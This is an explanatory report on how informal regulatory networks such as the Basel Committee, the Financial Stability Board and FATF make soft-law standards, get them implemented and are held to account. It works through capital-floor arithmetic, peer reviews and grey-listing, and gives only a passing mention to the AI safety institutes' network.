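# Accountability of informal regulatory networks: the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the AI safety institutes' network

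## What is an informal regulatory network, and what would holding it to account involve?

An informal regulatory network is a standing group of officials from national agencies who deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without a treaty and outside the usual diplomatic channels. Political scientists call this a transgovernmental network. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards for bank capital (the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first), among other things. Finance has several others, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation. The government institutes that test advanced AI models have also had a network since 2024.

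These groups produce soft law, meaning written norms that are not legally binding but that members expect one another to follow. The standard example is the 1988 Basel Accord, which asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adds up the results. A home loan of 100,000 dollars with a weight of 50 per cent counted as 50,000, so the bank needed 4,000 dollars of capital against it. According to the Basel Committee's own history, virtually every country with active international banks eventually introduced the framework, including non-members. Unelected officials agreed on these widely adopted rules, which raises the question of who can hold them to account.

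### Networks and treaty organisations

The academic idea goes back to *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), in which the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected to treating each state as a single actor. They called relations transgovernmental when sub-units of different governments interact directly, without control or close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter gave a broader definition, describing a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" working across borders.

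Keohane and Nye include loose political control in their definition of the concept. Slaughter's definition leaves open whether ministers know about and steer what their officials do abroad, so this has to be found out case by case. Her definition is more useful here because the older one settles in advance part of what an inquiry into accountability has to establish.

She also sorts networks by what they do. Information networks exchange data and good practice, enforcement networks help national agencies apply their own laws across borders, and harmonisation networks bring national rules towards a common standard. The Basel Committee exchanges information and harmonises rules. Harmonisation is the most controversial of these functions, since critics say this supposedly technical process ignores the winners and losers it creates at home.

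Informal regulatory networks contrast with organisations that states create by treaty, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is the comparison used below. When states make a treaty, the head of state or foreign ministry speaks for the whole country, negotiators spend years on a text, and governments sign and ratify it.

| | WTO | Basel Committee | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Treaty, signed in 1994 | Decision of central bank governors, 1974 | G20 decision, 2009 |
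| Legal personality | Yes, under the treaty | None | Yes, since 2013, as a Swiss association |
| Voting | Consensus in practice; one vote per member if that fails | Consensus | Consensus |
| Binding force | Obligations in international law | None | None |
| Courts | Panels rule on disputes; the appeals body stopped working in December 2019 | None | None of its own |

Treaty organisations vary in their rules. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, weights its members' votes, while the WTO counts them equally. A body can also have legal personality without the power to make binding decisions. The FSB is an association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, a legal form that lets it hold a budget and make contracts, but the Financial Stability Board's Articles of Association (2025) provide that its policy decisions "shall not be binding" and create no legal rights or obligations under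 the articles.

### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The Basel Committee grew out of the collapse in June 1974 of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank with large foreign exchange dealings. On 8 July the central bank governors met in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a meeting place. Henry Wallich (1974), in *Report on the BIS Governors' Meeting*, told his colleagues at the US Federal Reserve that the governors had discussed the Herstatt failure and possible rules for banks' liquidity, solvency and currency exposure. By the end of the year the governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich industrial countries, had set up the committee.

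The Basel Committee began with a modest brief. The Bank for International Settlements (1975) announced the Committee in a press release of 12 February, which described a body of experts who would help the governors with "surveillance and exchange of information" and did not mention setting standards. The economist Charles Goodhart (2011), in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, finds that the governors worried most about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and the sustainability of international capital flows, and less about how home and host countries should divide the supervision of a foreign branch. Yet the Committee's first paper, the "Concordat" of 1975, dealt with that division, which suggests that the officials had some room to set their own agenda from the start. Capital standards followed in the 1980s, after the Latin American debt crisis.

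The Basel Committee's charter dates only from January 2013. A published collection of international law documents reprints it with the entry "In force: not applicable", because under the charter the Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". But the charter also commits members to implement the Committee's standards on a timetable the Committee sets, and to undergo reviews of whether they have done so. The next section discusses how these provisions fit together.

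The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, each a country or the European Union with its own regulators and rules. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists the members, which are all central banks or bank supervisors. None is a finance ministry. The United States has four members and many countries have one. The Russian central bank is still listed, although it has lost access to BIS meetings and services. The Committee widened its membership in 2009 and 2014. The BIS provides the secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on loan from member institutions.

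The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Basel Committee. It endorses major decisions, approves the charter and appoints the chair. Its members run the institutions that send delegates to the Committee, so the overseers are mostly the delegates' superiors. This may be effective supervision, but it involves nobody from outside the profession.

The FSB has more political origins. As Slaughter recounts in a companion article, *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (2004), the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven set up the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999, based on a report by the president of the German central bank. The G20 replaced the Forum with the FSB in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. The members adopted a charter that September, and G20 leaders endorsed a strengthened version, the Financial Stability Board's charter (2012),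 at their Los Cabos summit. The FSB incorporated as a Swiss association on 28 January 2013, a step that the Financial Stability Board (2018) described as part of a gradual approach to making itself an institution.

The annex to the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) articles names 68 members: 58 authorities from 25 jurisdictions, four international financial institutions, and six standard setters and similar groups, one of which is the Basel Committee. All of them sit in the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body. Unlike the Basel Committee, the FSB includes finance ministries. John Schindler, its secretary general, argued in an FSB speech of July 2026 that their membership ties the FSB's consensus to governments' policy priorities, and that the consensus has shifted as those priorities have changed. If he is right, the FSB fits Slaughter's definition of a network better than Keohane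 and Nye's.

This report also refers to three related networks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of stock and bond markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) brings together insurance regulators. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

### Why governments choose the informal form

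The usual case for informality starts with speed. A soft-law standard needs no ratification, and the Committee can amend one at its next meeting. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance of Banking Regulation* (2023) names speed, flexibility and technical skill as advantages in a field where products and risks keep changing. The Committee's record on speed is mixed. It published its consultation paper for the first accord in December 1987 and the final text in July 1988, but Basel II, the 2004 replacement, took almost six years to prepare. Informality removes the ratification stage but does not resolve disagreements.

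Expertise is a stronger reason. A network brings together bank examiners, who can argue about the treatment of a derivative without going through diplomats. The drawback is that these officials share a professional outlook. Slaughter (2004), in *A Just World Order*, reports the complaint that they come to see political trade-offs as neutral technical choices.

Informality also lets officials offer tentative concessions that they would never put on the public record. Schindler recalled a former FSB chair's view that the most important work happens outside the formal sessions, where officials can speak frankly and look for a compromise. The legal scholar Sol Picciotto, whom Slaughter cites, traces the networks' lack of legitimacy to this same informality and confidentiality.

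Finally, members can leave easily. Any FSB member may withdraw at any time or stand aside from work that conflicts with its own law or policy. The Basel charter has no withdrawal clause, but a member that departs from a Basel standard faces no legal penalty. A government that would hesitate for years over a treaty can therefore join a network knowing that it keeps the final decision.

A less flattering explanation is that some parties benefit from informality. The 2023 chapter draws on the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, who argues that rich jurisdictions, their financial industries and their specialised regulators all gain from an arrangement that offers some coordination and still lets them bend the rules at home. Jonathan Macey, also a legal scholar, saw the capital accords as a way for regulators to protect their autonomy against international competition. Neither account excludes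 the practical reasons, speed and expertise. But Verdier's account, unlike those reasons alone, explains why governments kept enforcement so loose after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when many commentators blamed patchy national implementation for the standards' failure.

### What accountability and legitimacy mean

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The decision-maker has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences. Information, debate and consequences must all be possible, so an agency that publishes everything but answers to nobody is transparent but not accountable.

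Bovens allows the consequences to be informal, such as damage to a reputation, which matters a good deal for networks. In *The Quest for Accountability in Transnational Regulatory Networks*, Andres Gonzalez-Watty (2016) applied this idea to the Basel Committee. He observes that the Committee is not subject to statutes, courts and parliaments in the ordinary way, and that no treaty gives it a mandate it could be measured against. So he searched the international financial press and the Committee's own documents for exchanges in which someone demanded an account, the Committee responded, and a judgement and some consequence followed.

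He found five such exchanges, which concerned Basel II's minimum capital rules, its treatment of lending to small and medium-sized firms, the complexity of Basel III (the package that followed the crisis), the alleged harm to American banks, and the delay in Basel III's timetable. In his account, a shared professional language made these exchanges much easier, while the Occupy movement's angry but general complaints were less likely to be heard. His choice of sources makes that result more likely, since the financial press mostly carries the views of people who already speak the language. He also concedes that the critics may have lacked any recognised authority to demand an account.

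That leaves open who the forum should be. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), distinguish a delegation view, on which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation view, on which they answer to those their decisions affect. For a national regulator the two groups overlap heavily, because the voters who elect the legislature also live under the rules. They overlap less for the Basel Committee, because the governors and, further back, the legislatures of 28 jurisdictions delegated its power, but its decisions also affect others, such as a small firm seeking a loan in a non-member country that adopted the standard.

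The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes its accountability in line with the delegation view. Its *Organisational Structure and Governance* says that, beyond its members, the FSB is accountable through published reports and, in particular, progress reports to the G20's leaders, finance ministers and central bank governors. In Bovens's terms, this provides information, mainly to the governments that set up the FSB. Evidence is needed to establish whether debate and consequences follow.

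Legitimacy is a separate idea, and arguments about networks tend to confuse its two senses. It can mean the right to set rules for others, or others' acceptance of that right. A body can have either without the other. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), addressed the first sense and described two sources of the right to rule. Input legitimacy comes from the participation or consent of the governed. Output legitimacy comes from solving their problems effectively.

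Defenders of financial networks have relied on both input and output claims. The Bank for International Settlements makes an input claim in an account of its own history, where it says that ultimate political responsibility for financial standards stays with domestic policymakers. The claim that experts keep banks safe is an output claim, and the financial crisis badly damaged its credibility. Whether the remaining problem should be called a "democratic deficit" is disputed, as discussed later.

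### The test on a domestic regulator

Bovens's definition is easiest to understand when applied to an ordinary agency. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and is one of the four American members of the Basel Committee. Suppose it decides, without foreign involvement, to raise the minimum capital those banks must hold.

Holding an agency to account starts with information. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules, an agency must publish its proposal with reasons and open a public file, the docket. Anyone may request further documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

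In the debate that follows, banks, academics and members of the public send written comments, and the agency must respond to the significant ones before it issues a final rule. Congressional committees can also summon the comptroller and ask questions in public that the comptroller cannot easily ignore.

A court can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly. Congress can overturn the rule or rewrite the agency's statute, and the president can dismiss the comptroller.

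The agency therefore passes the test, but it is more accountable to some people than to others. A bank that objects to a strict rule can sue because the rule costs it money. A depositor who thinks a rule is too lax would struggle to persuade a court that she has suffered an injury it can hear. People who submit comments get debate, but they cannot impose consequences on their own. A borrower in another country who is affected through an American bank has no vote in the matter. The test is therefore useful for showing, forum by forum, who can learn what, who can demand a reply, and who can do something about it.

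When a proposal goes through the Basel Committee first, the comptroller's staff negotiate the capital increase abroad, then publish it for comment at home. Every domestic step still takes place, but only after 28 jurisdictions have settled the main terms. Slaughter argues that officials should answer at home for their work in networks as fully as for their domestic work. In 2004 she called American agencies' observance of domestic procedure in international talks "spotty at best". The Basel charter now requires the Committee to publish draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days. This lets outsiders respond before the text is final, but gives them no recourse to a court or legislature at that stage.

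The consumer group Public Citizen proposed closing the gap by applying American procedure to the negotiating position, with a public record, a comment period and, presumably, review by a judge. That would restore all three of Bovens's elements before the deal was made. Publishing the position in advance would also show the other 27 jurisdictions how far the delegation was prepared to go.

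## How does a standard with no legal force come to bind banks?

A Basel standard binds a bank only through the law of the country that supervises it. Members of the Committee agree a text, the central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse it, and each national authority then implements it through domestic law or supervisory rules. A bank that breaks the resulting rule answers to its own supervisor, not to the Committee. Explaining why Basel standards bind banks therefore means explaining why national authorities usually adopt them when they are free not to.

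### From agreement to balance sheet: the output floor

Since Basel II, supervisors have let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their assets are. A lower estimate means lower risk-weighted assets, and so less capital. Studies by the Committee after the financial crisis found that different banks' models gave very different results for similar assets, which made their capital ratios hard to compare. The output floor, part of the 2017 package that completed Basel III, limits how much a bank can save in this way. The bank works out its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard percentages that the Committee prescribes. It then applies this formula:

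risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model total) and (72.5% × standard total)

Suppose a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets as $400bn using its own models and $700bn using the standard method. The floor is 72.5 per cent of $700bn, or $507.5bn, and the bank has to use that figure because it is higher than $400bn. The Basel III standard for core capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, is 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. At 7 per cent in total, the bank's requirement rises from $28bn to about $35.5bn, although its loans have not changed.

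If the bank kept only $28bn, its ratio would fall to 5.5 per cent. It would still meet the 4.5 per cent minimum, but it would have used up part of the buffer, and Basel III requires a bank at that level to retain at least 80 per cent of its earnings. To pay dividends freely again, it would have to add $7.5bn of capital, from profits or new shares, or shrink. Without new capital, it would need to cut the standard total from $700bn to about $552bn, because 72.5 per cent of $552bn is $400bn.

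The Committee phased in the floor over several years and postponed the start by one year because of the pandemic. The timetable would affect the example bank as follows if its balance sheet stayed the same.

| Year | Floor | Floor amount | Risk-weighted assets used | Core capital at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | $350bn | $400bn | $28.0bn |
| 2024 | 55% | $385bn | $400bn | $28.0bn |
| 2025 | 60% | $420bn | $420bn | $29.4bn |
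| 2026 | 65% | $455bn | $455bn | $31.9bn |
| 2027 | 70% | $490bn | $490bn | $34.3bn |
| 2028 | 72.5% | $507.5bn | $507.5bn | $35.5bn |

The Committee published a consultation paper on capital floors in December 2014. Its members argued for three years, mainly over the level of the floor, before they reached consensus, and the governors and heads of supervision endorsed the package in December 2017. By then, each member had committed to adopt the rule domestically, but no bank yet had any new obligation.

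Jurisdictions have honoured that commitment at different speeds and with changes. The European Union passed its regulation in 2024. Its floor started at 50 per cent in 2025 and reaches 72.5 per cent only in 2030, with temporary relief for some company loans and mortgages. In 2026 the bank in the example would need $31.9bn of core capital on the Committee's timetable but $28bn in the EU, where the 55 per cent floor does not yet affect it. The UK will start in 2027. In the United States, the agencies' 2023 proposal "failed to get public acceptance" and they had not announced a new timetable, according to the FSB's interim *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (October 2025). Large American banks do have a different kind of floor, because a 2010 statute, which Congress passed without waiting for Basel, stops them from using models to reduce their requirements below those that apply to banks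 generally.

Once a domestic rule is in force, supervisors enforce it like any other. The bank reports its ratio, usually every quarter, and its supervisor checks the calculation. If the ratio is too low, the supervisor can limit payouts, demand a plan to restore capital and, as a last resort, take away the bank's licence. The standard's legal force therefore comes entirely from domestic law.

The Basel Committee's overseers reported on 9 March 2026 that about 75 per cent of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards "or will shortly" (press release, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*). The figure includes promised rules as well as finished ones, and gives a small banking system the same weight as the American one.

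### Grades and reviews by other regulators

The Committee presses its members mainly through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which it set up in 2012. The programme's public dashboard shows each member's progress on each standard, from no draft to a rule in force. In a more demanding part of the programme, a team of officials from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, lists the deviations and uses data from the jurisdiction's banks to estimate the effect of each one. If a lenient national definition cuts a bank's risk-weighted assets from $100bn to $95bn, for example, it raises a capital ratio of 10 per cent by about half a percentage point. The Committee then publishes the team's report with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

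The best evidence that these grades matter is that several regulators have amended their rules during an assessment, before the Committee published the result. The reports list these amendments. They show that officials dislike a bad grade from their peers, but not that officials will give up something valuable to avoid one, since many of the amendments closed drafting gaps that cost the banks little. The EU received a poor overall grade in 2014 and kept most of the provisions that caused it.

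RCAP also works better on content than on timing, since a member can earn a good grade for rules it introduced years late. The FSB's interim report found strong compliance in the consistency grades, but also that many members had adopted the 2010 standards well after the Committee's deadlines.

The FSB runs its own peer reviews, which its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as an obligation of membership. Each covers either many topics in one country or one topic across many countries. A topic review published on 9 October 2026 looked at whether governments could supply emergency public funding to a large failing bank. *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, says that fewer than half of jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use. The reviewers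 recommended that authorities decide in advance what funding they could offer, give it a clear legal basis and make sure they could recover any losses.

The Turkish newspaper Dünya, in *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*, adds that the review covered 19 jurisdictions and that only the United States, the UK, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, which the FSB first published in 2011. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, before the review, and the Swiss government had to arrange its rescue with public liquidity support. If fifteen years of monitoring and a crisis of that size left most jurisdictions short of the standard, peer review on its own looks weak. But it does produce information that parliaments and journalists can use, and that few of them could have assembled themselves.

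The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have run a third kind of examination, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, since 1999. Their staff visit a country, test how its banks would cope with a severe recession, and often grade its supervisors against the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*. Since 2010, the IMF has required countries with the largest financial sectors to undergo the stability part of the assessment, which remains voluntary for other countries.

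The *Core Principles* cover matters such as the supervisor's independence and its powers to inspect banks. They do not require countries outside the Committee to adopt Basel II or III, though governments and their advisers can easily miss this when a report recommends "alignment with international standards". The programme's influence is easiest to see when a country borrows from the IMF, because the Fund can make banking reforms a condition of its loans. Elsewhere the recommendations are advice, and their effect is hard to separate from what a government already meant to do.

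### Domestic statutes and access to foreign markets

Some national laws refer to the Basel Committee's standards. Under the UK's Financial Services Act 2021, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, must "have regard to" relevant Basel standards when it makes capital rules. It must also consider the UK's standing as a place for international banks and the effect on lending. "Have regard to" means the regulator must consider the standards seriously but may depart from them. The duty therefore makes the Basel standards the starting point, and the regulator has to explain any departure.

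The legal effect is fairly clear but modest. In January 2025 the Authority delayed the remaining Basel III rules, including the floor, until 2027 to see what the United States would do. The statute permitted the delay, and the Authority gave more weight to a foreign competitor's likely behaviour than to the Committee's timetable.

Access to foreign markets gives regulators a more tangible reason to follow the standards. EU law treats a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a bank only if the European Commission has found that the foreign country's rules are at least equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise the lender must treat it as a loan to an ordinary company. A sound bank without a credit rating might carry a risk weight of 40 per cent, and an unrated company 100 per cent. If the EU lender holds capital equal to 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a €100m loan requires €2.8m of capital in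 the first case and €7m in the second. Banks in a country without an equivalence decision therefore find it more expensive to borrow from EU banks, and have a reason to press their own regulator to obtain one.

The UK inherited this system and is replacing it. The government published regulations for a new Overseas Prudential Requirements Regime on 22 October 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *FinReg Monthly Update* (2026).

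The incentive is clear but only loosely tied to the Basel timetable. The Commission judges a country's regime as a whole, and it has recognised the United States since 2014 despite all the American delays. Equivalence probably works as a minimum threshold that encourages countries outside the main financial centres to adopt the general framework but does little to make large countries finish it.

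### Investors and rating agencies

The common claim that markets punish countries and banks that fall short of Basel standards has some support in the case of banks. Well before the Basel III capital rules applied in full, large European banks were publishing the capital ratios they would have under the final rules, because analysts asked for them. A bank with a weak ratio under the final rules could not rely on the transition period to protect its share price.

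The evidence is weaker for countries. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political economist Andrew Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Their governments had strong reasons to impress foreign investors and adopted many international standards, but often did not enforce them, which Walter called "mock compliance". He found it most likely where real compliance was costly to domestic businesses and outsiders could not easily tell whether compliance was real. Bank supervision fits this description, since investors can read a capital rule but cannot see how strictly examiners apply it.

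Rating agencies are also a less direct channel than they appear. Standard & Poor's, for example, calculates its own capital measure using its own risk weights, which allows it to compare banks under different national rules. The more investors rely on such measures, the less they depend on whether a country has implemented Basel.

### Why countries outside the Committee adopt its standards

The 1988 accord spread well beyond the Committee's members, and its successors have partly done so too, even though the Committee wrote Basel II and III for large, internationally active banks. Many poorer countries have few such banks and few specialists to supervise complex rules.

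In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017), the political scientists Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz used surveys of bank regulators outside the Committee and found that adoption was widespread but selective. Many non-members, for instance, use the standard percentages and do not let banks use their own models. The output floor has no effect there, because banks already hold capital against the full standard total.

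A later article, *Regulatory Convergence in the Financial Periphery* (2019), argues that a regulator's decision to adopt Basel standards depends on its links with other regulators through cross-border banking. A bank from a developing country that wants to open a branch abroad must convince the foreign supervisor that it is well regulated at home, and a recognised standard is the simplest way to do so. A regulator that hosts foreign banks finds it easier to work with their home supervisors if both use the same framework. Jones developed the argument with country studies in *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020). Politicians may adopt Basel standards to signal that their country is safe for foreign investment, while officials absorb the standards through training and contact with their peers. Ethiopia's government kept foreign banks out and used the country's banks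 to direct credit to its own priorities, so it had little reason to adopt the standards and largely did not.

These findings suggest that a regulator can have good reasons to adopt a rule even when she doubts that it fits her country, because the benefit comes from being seen to use the same rule as everyone else. They do not prove that the standards suit the countries that adopt them. The evidence combines statistical associations with interviews, so we cannot tell exactly how much each motive contributes. But this explanation accounts for the main facts better than simple coercion does, particularly why adoption is so uneven among countries that face similar advice from the IMF.

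This finding raises a problem for accountability. A member jurisdiction can at least argue its case before the text is final. The FSB has Regional Consultative Groups for non-members, but its interim report describes their purpose as interaction and promoting implementation in each region. The groups have no vote in the Plenary.

### FATF grey-listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no more legal authority than the Basel Committee, but it can do more damage. It publishes a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and a shorter black list that includes Iran and North Korea. It and its regional sister bodies assess more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which are not FATF members.

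Before a country is grey-listed, officials from other countries assess its laws and enforcement against the FATF's 40 recommendations. A country with serious failings normally gets a year to improve. If it does not do enough, the FATF's plenary can list it, and the government commits to an action plan with deadlines. The country leaves the list once the plenary is satisfied that it has completed the plan and a visiting team has confirmed this.

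The FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries, but banks face heavy fines at home if they handle criminal money. They therefore ask more questions about payments to and from these countries, which takes time, and may decide that some customers are not worth the trouble. In the EU, extra checks are also a legal duty. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's non-binding one, and EU banks must carry out extra checks on business involving them. Much of the cost of the banks' caution and these checks falls on the listed countries.

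The usual estimate of that cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper by IMF staff members Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They also estimated separate reductions of 3.0 per cent of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9 per cent in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6 per cent in other flows such as bank loans.

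Listed countries differ from others in ways that would put off investors anyway, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. With many possible differences and only 89 countries, a researcher who picks the control variables by hand can easily pick the wrong ones. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select, from a large set of candidates, the variables that help predict the outcome, and then estimated the effect of listing with those held constant. This is a reasonable way to choose controls, but it cannot account for causes missing from the data. If a corruption scandal frightens investors and also leads to a listing, the estimated effect of listing may include the effect of the scandal. The estimate is also very large and is an average over a fairly small group of listed countries. It would be safer to treat it as good evidence of a substantial effect than as a forecast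 for the next country on the list.

Governments also seem to respond to listing. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF wanted. The pressure can be strong even before a listing. In 2022 South Africa's parliament amended five statutes in a single bill as the country tried to stay off the list. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025.

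The grey list is therefore the best-documented case of soft law that coerces, but it is not typical of the networks in this report. The Basel Committee publishes poor grades without any warning that other countries' banks have to act on. One likely reason is that a list of jurisdictions behind on Basel III would have included the United States and the UK, two of the countries with the most influence over whether such a list existed.

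### How much goes unimplemented

The FSB has recently assessed how much this pressure achieves. In 2025 the South African presidency of the G20 asked it to review how it monitors the post-crisis reforms, because members were worried that governments were losing interest in them. In June the FSB (2025) appointed Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, to lead the review, which he promised would be "balanced and independent". The rest of the group were serving members of the Plenary: the heads of the Saudi central bank, the German financial regulator and the BIS, and a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan. An outside chair makes the review somewhat more independent, but most of the reviewers come from institutions whose work was under review.

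The group concluded in its interim report of October 2025 that "full, timely and consistent implementation has not been completely achieved". Quarles wrote in his foreword of a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The group relied on existing monitoring and did no new checks, so its report also omits whatever earlier reviews missed.

Governments had gone furthest with the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis. Rules for over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that firms trade directly with each other and that spread losses in 2008, were largely complete. Pay rules were more advanced in banks than in insurers and asset managers. Larger gaps remained in the rules for failing banks, where some jurisdictions lacked legal powers or funding arrangements, and in the rules for money market funds and other investment funds that can face sudden withdrawals. The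 report suggested, without testing either explanation, that the memory of the crisis had driven the early work and that the pandemic later drew regulators' attention elsewhere.

The report found that only a few jurisdictions had still to finalise Basel III's rules on the output floor, but some of them have large banking systems. Mexico had not published a draft, Türkiye had only a draft, and the UK and the United States had yet to implement the rules. The rules on market risk, which cover losses on securities and other positions that banks trade, were further behind. The EU and the UK had final rules but had delayed them, the United States had no final rules, and Argentina and Australia had taken no steps. By the time Basel III is fully in place, nearly 20 years will have passed since work on it began.

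The report accepted that jurisdictions decide when and how to implement the rules, and it said that the FSB's work rests on an expectation that members will carry out measures to which they "by definition all agreed". This commitment among colleagues seems strong enough to get most members to adopt most of the rules eventually, but it fails where a large jurisdiction finds a rule expensive or unpopular at home. Announcing the report, the FSB (2025) said that the gaps in implementation left the financial system vulnerable to shocks. The interim report also credited the reforms already in force with helping to prevent a more severe crisis in 2023, so the FSB sees value even in incomplete implementation.

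The group originally planned to use its second report to assess the FSB's monitoring tools and recommend improvements. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) said the next phase would identify the causes of the slowdown and find better ways to promote implementation. The second report appeared in mid-October 2026. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* summarises it as an examination of how the FSB's "policy development process can help improve implementation outcomes", which suggests that it covers how the FSB drafts recommendations as well as how it checks them afterwards.

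The interim report noted that monitoring can show that a policy is flawed, sets requirements at the wrong level, or does not take account of domestic conditions. If these problems often cause delay, more peer reviews would mostly produce more reports of non-compliance, and the remedy is to find out, before governments agree to the rules, what legislatures and regulators can accept. If delays happen mainly because governments agree to rules and then lose interest, better drafting will not achieve much.

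In the same week, at the request of the American presidency of the G20, the FSB proposed eight principles for modernising regulation and supervision, after some countries had complained that capital and liquidity requirements held back growth. It invited comments until 8 January 2027. Infobae's *Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera internacional propone modernizar supervisión de bancos* (2026) reports that the principles include a commitment to implement international standards in a way that fits each country's legal framework and circumstances, and that they aim to preserve or improve the financial system's present resilience. Such a commitment would let a regulator defend considerable divergence from the standards as a fit with local circumstances, and would leave peer reviewers less basis for criticising it.

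## Who takes the decisions, and what can outsiders see?

A network's members must agree on a standard before peer reviewers can criticise a country for ignoring it. Specialists from the member institutions do most of the drafting, and their superiors settle the remaining points. Outsiders normally see the text twice, when the network asks for comments and when it publishes the final version.

### How the Basel Committee reaches a decision

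A Basel Committee proposal usually starts in a working group, where experts from the member institutions draft the text. The working groups support four standing groups of senior officials, which cover risk assessment, supervision, standard-setting and outreach. A standing group passes the draft to the full Committee, which generally meets three times a year. Each member institution may send one representative, such as a head of supervision or a deputy governor, who should have the authority to commit the institution. American authorities therefore have four representatives, while South Africa has one.

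The Committee decides by consensus under its charter, which does not define the word or provide for a vote if consensus fails. A few members can therefore delay a text, as happened during the three-year argument over the output floor. Members also promise to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests", but outsiders cannot check whether they keep this promise.

The Committee publishes its draft standards, collects comments and revises the text. Major decisions then go to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which usually announces its view in a short press release. In the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision reaffirm expectation to implement Basel III* (2025), for instance, the group unanimously repeated that members should implement Basel III in full. It also said that the Committee would publish a voluntary framework for banks' climate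 risk disclosures, for countries to consider. The Committee had consulted the public on such disclosures in 2023, when a compulsory version was still possible. Outsiders cannot learn from the press release which members had wanted a compulsory framework or why they gave way.

### Consensus in the FSB Plenary

The FSB's Plenary is larger, with 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and 14 from international organisations and standard setters. The FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) bases each jurisdiction's number of seats on the size of its economy and financial markets and on how it organises financial regulation. The United States has three seats, Switzerland two and Singapore one. Under the FSB's updated *Procedural Guidelines* (2021), a jurisdiction that sends two or three representatives seats one of them behind the table rather than at it, with the same right to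 speak. When the European Central Bank gained a second place at the table for its banking supervisors in 2016, France, Germany and Italy had to take turns giving one up.

Policy work normally moves from temporary working groups to a standing committee of at most 25 people, and then to the Plenary. Every member should have a place on at least one committee, but no member sits on all of them, so many join the discussion of a given proposal late. The Plenary meets in person only about twice a year and does much of its business by circulating papers. Members usually get at least eight weekdays to comment, and the secretariat assumes that a member who sends nothing has no comments. A large authority with specialists in every subject can manage this easily, but a small one may end up supporting a text that nobody there had time to read closely.

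A representative who disagrees can ask for more time, request a discussion, or have a minority view recorded in the meeting summary. The charter requires consensus for the final decision but, like the Basel Committee's, does not define the term. The FSB's articles come close to defining it for the association's own affairs, such as its budget, by treating a decision as approved by the Plenary if nobody objects after a proper opportunity to do so.

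In his Financial Stability Board speech of July 2026, Schindler accepted that recent shifts in consensus may have been larger or faster than earlier ones. His advice to members explains how they bring such shifts about. They should send their most senior people, talk to those who disagree during coffee breaks, and arrive with a proposal, because colleagues will accept a different plan more readily than a request to do nothing. A member that only wants to block a text therefore has a formal right to do so but is in a weak position in practice. Schindler was defending the FSB against claims that multilateral cooperation is dying, so his confidence in the FSB's results deserves some caution. But he had little reason to exaggerate how much persuasion happens in informal conversations, which are not minuted.

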